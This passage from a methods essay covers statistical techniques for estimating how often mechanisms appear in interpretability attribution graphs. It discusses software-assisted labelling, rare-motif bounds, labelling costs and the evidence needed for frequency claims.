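where $\sigma^2_{f-m}$ is the variance of the software's errors and $\sigma^2_f$ the variance of its labels. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that for a simple average, this is what survey statisticians call the difference estimator.

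Suppose there are 2,200 graphs and, for now, that people could read all of them. They label a random 200. The software reports the motif in 62 of these and the people report it in 50, with 44 graphs in common. The software therefore raised 18 false alarms and missed 6 cases, so it over-reports by 12 graphs in 200, or 6 percentage points. It reports the motif in 580 of the other 2,000 graphs, or 29%. Subtracting the 6 points gives a corrected estimate of 23%, with a margin of ±5.1 points.

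The gain over the 200 human labels alone, which give 25% ± 6.0, is small. The 2,000 extra graphs hardly contribute to the margin, and nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about the software's error rate, which the team knows only from 200 graphs. With less accurate software, the interval can even be wider than the one from human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a weight $\lambda$ on the software's contribution:

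$$\hat p_\lambda = \bar m + \lambda\,(\bar f_N - \bar f_n).$$

Here $\bar m$ is the frequency in the human labels, and $\bar f_N$ and $\bar f_n$ are the software's frequencies in the large and small sets. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 removes the software's frequencies from the estimate, and setting it to 1 gives the earlier formula. In the example, the best $\lambda$ is about 0.61.

The Rogan–Gladen correction, which uses the software's sensitivity and specificity, is another option. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared it with the prediction-powered methods for yes-or-no labels from a language model. They proved that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples, and that the version with the best $\lambda$ has the smallest possible variance. The table applies their variance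 formulas to the example, and to worse software with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 80%.

| Method | Estimate | Margin in points | Margin with worse software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software's labels, uncorrected | 29% | ±2.0, around the wrong value | ±2.0, around the wrong value |
| 200 human labels | 25% | ±6.0 | ±6.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 22% | ±6.5 | ±15.5 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 23% | ±5.1 | ±7.2 |
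| PPI++ | 24% | ±4.4 | ±5.6 |

Rogan–Gladen does badly here because it uses the 200 human labels only to estimate the software's error rates, not to estimate the motif's frequency directly. It is still the right method if the team estimates the error rates from a separate set of graphs, chosen to include plenty with and without the motif.

These corrections work only if the team chooses the graphs for human reading at random, with known probabilities. Under that condition, according to *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), one method of this family gives valid results even if the language model's labels are arbitrarily biased. The probabilities can differ, so people can read half of the graphs that the software flags and a tenth of the others, as long as the team weights each graph accordingly. The team must also finish tuning the software before the human labelling. If it adjusts the software's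 instructions until its labels match the 200 human verdicts, the software will look more accurate on those graphs than it is on the other 2,000.

Estimating a frequency takes a lot of human labelling even with good software. In a test on news headlines, *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) estimated what share were misinformation, using three inexpensive language models as judges. Its method needed 616 human labels to produce an interval 10 percentage points wide, and the best competing method needed 742. By the planning formula above, a fixed sample of about 380 human labels would give the same width without any software. The extra labels let researchers check the result at any time and stop when the interval is narrow enough. Stopping this way would make an ordinary interval invalid.

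### Going back to the unread graphs

Prediction-powered inference uses human labels to correct the software's labels, but it can't supply human labels for graphs that people can't read. In the 400-graph study, it would make the estimate for the 100 readable graphs more precise but would not narrow the 75-point gap.

The same two-phase idea can narrow that gap if the team puts its extra effort into the unread graphs. Survey organisations do this when they send their best interviewers to a random subset of the households that didn't answer. The team could draw 60 of the 300 unread graphs at random and study them much more intensively, using larger graphs, a second transcoder and experiments on the model. Suppose it can then read 40 of the 60 and finds the motif in 8.

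The 60 graphs stand for 75% of the corpus. At least 8 and at most 28 of them contain the motif, so the bounds become

$$0.15 + 0.75\times\frac{8}{60} = 25\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.15 + 0.75\times\frac{28}{60} = 50\%.$$

The range has shrunk from 75 points to 25, not counting sampling error. Without sampling, the team would have had to read 200 of the 300 graphs to narrow it that much. The subset must be random, though, because if readers choose the 60 graphs that look easiest, the result applies only to those 60.

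### Rare motifs

A motif that never appears in a sample may still exist. If its true frequency is $p$, the chance of missing it in 300 independent graphs is $(1-p)^{300}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 1%. The 95% upper limit on its frequency is therefore about 1%. For $n$ independent graphs without the motif, the limit is about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. A limit of 0.1% would take about 3,000 such graphs.

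The 300 graphs have to be ones that could have shown the motif. If a quarter of graphs are readable, the team needs to trace about 1,200 to get 300 readable ones, and the 1% limit doesn't apply to the 900 unreadable ones. If readers notice the motif in only 70% of the graphs that have it, the limit rises to about 1.4%.

When software searches for a rare motif, its false alarms can outnumber the real cases. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives an example from content moderation in which 0.1% of posts break the rules. If software wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the other posts, about half of the posts it flags are false alarms. By the rule of three, a team would need to test its software on 3,000 graphs without the motif, and get no false alarms, to show that its false-alarm rate is below one in 1,000.

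Having people check every flag is easier. Suppose the software flags 40 of 10,000 readable graphs, and people confirm 15. The frequency is at least 0.15%. The software may have missed others, so people also read a random 300 of the 9,960 unflagged graphs. If they find none, up to about 1% of the unflagged graphs, or about 99, could still contain the motif. The upper limit on the frequency is therefore about 1.1%, more than seven times the lower limit. Reading 3,000 unflagged graphs without finding the motif would reduce the upper limit to about 0.25%.

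### Motifs nobody has seen yet

A catalogue also leaves out kinds of motif that haven't come up at all. Readers can estimate how often new kinds will turn up with a method named after Alan Turing and his wartime colleague I. J. Good. The chance that the next observation is of a new kind is roughly

$$\frac{\text{kinds seen exactly once}}{\text{total observations}}.$$

Suppose a team reads 100 randomly chosen graphs, names the main mechanism in each, and finds 30 kinds, 12 of which occur only once. The estimated chance that the next graph's main mechanism will be a new kind is 12%, because exactly 12 of the 100 graphs have a mechanism that would be new to someone who had read the other 99. If the team records several motifs per graph, it can estimate how many new kinds the next graph will add by dividing the number of kinds that occurred in only one graph by the number of graphs.

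The estimate depends on how finely the team divides mechanisms into kinds. If it counts recall through Texas and recall through California as two kinds, many kinds will occur only once and the catalogue will look far from complete. The method also needs a random sample. In a collection of case studies, people stop publishing a mechanism once it is familiar, so the share of kinds that occur once reflects their choices about what to publish. A 12% estimate from readable graphs leaves out any mechanism that the transcoder can't show. The number of missing kinds also remains unknown, since the 12% could be one fairly common kind or hundreds of rare ones.

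### What it costs

At one to two hours per graph, reading 400 graphs would take one person 400 to 800 hours, or 10 to 20 working weeks. That rate applies when the method works, and Lindsey and colleagues say that experiments to check the result can take longer. Looking for a single defined motif is quicker. If each graph takes ten minutes, the 100 readable graphs would take about 17 hours. Teams could usefully record how long readers spend on the other 300 before giving up.

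Annotating all 400 graphs with the software of Patel and colleagues would cost $20 to $240, at 5 to 60 cents a graph, and would give the team a named set of roles for each one. On 15 reference graphs, the software placed an average of 208 features per graph into groups, compared with 34 for human annotators. Its groups also outscored the human groups in the feature-matching test with three different scoring models, though one of these was the model the software uses.

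The money doesn't cover checking whether the groups explain anything, and for addition they mostly didn't. Some of the errors start before the grouping. When a language model had to pick the right description of a feature from ten options, it succeeded 80% of the time. Patel and colleagues note that the software doesn't work backwards from the output, whereas people often do. The team would still need to run experiments on the original model.

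A sensible budget therefore combines software and human labels. In the example with 2,200 graphs, the software would cost $110 to $1,320, and 200 human labels would take 200 to 400 hours at the full rate. PPI++ gives the same margin of error as about 370 human labels alone, so the software saves about 170 human readings, or 170 to 340 hours. If only a quarter of graphs are readable, people would have to open about 800 to label 200.

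### How much evidence each claim needs

Most authors don't need any of this for the claims they most want to make. The cost rises with the strength of the claim.

| Claim | Minimum evidence | Wording it supports |
|---|---|---|
| The mechanism exists | One graph, an experiment on the original model, and the number of prompts tried | "The model does this on this prompt" |
| It recurs | A written rule for what counts as a match, several prompts that don't share a template, and a baseline | "We found it in 9 of 12 prompts that we wrote" |
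| It has a certain frequency in readable graphs | A random sample from a named frame, separate from the graphs in which the team noticed the motif, with a flow table, a Wilson interval and a measured error rate for the readers | "It appears in 60% of readable graphs (50% to 69%)" |
| It has a certain frequency in the corpus | All of the above, plus bounds for the unread graphs or a follow-up of a random subset of them | "It appears in 15% to 90% of graphs" |
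| It is rare | The number of graphs that could have shown it, and the share of real cases that readers detect | "It appears in fewer than 1% of readable graphs" |
| It is universal | The same count, with the same definition and the same tokens, in many models that differ in design and training | "It appears in at least 40% of graphs in each of 12 models" |

Words such as "often" and "usually" belong in the third row or below. An author who has only case studies can replace them with a count, such as "in four of our nine case studies", which is accurate and takes no extra work.

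### Is it worth the effort?

Many interpretability researchers would say that their field can't justify the more time-consuming options, because it is still looking for the right concepts and could spend those 400 hours building better tools instead of counting. The counts might also become outdated, since a frequency measured on today's readable graphs could change once a new tool makes other graphs readable. Lindsey and colleagues expect that cross-layer transcoders are not the best long-term way to understand models, and think it quite likely that they will publish significantly different methods.

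This is a good reason not to demand a frequency in every paper. A paper that reports a new mechanism on one prompt is useful without one, and its readers lose little if it omits the word "often". A 30-item checklist is justified for clinical trials because they guide treatment, but few motif counts have such consequences. People would also have to repeat their verdicts for each new tool.

The objection is weaker against the flow table. Its numbers come from work the team has already done, and the only extra task is logging the prompts it tries. The sample also remains useful after the tool is replaced, because anyone can trace the same 400 positions with a better transcoder and compare the results.

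A full count makes sense when a conclusion depends on a motif's frequency, as with the claim that a mechanism becomes more common in larger models, or that a circuit for refusing harmful requests is active on most such requests. Several teams could share the work. Twenty people could annotate 400 graphs of an open model if each spent 20 to 40 hours, and if they used a checklist of 20 motifs, they could estimate the frequency of all 20 from the same readings.
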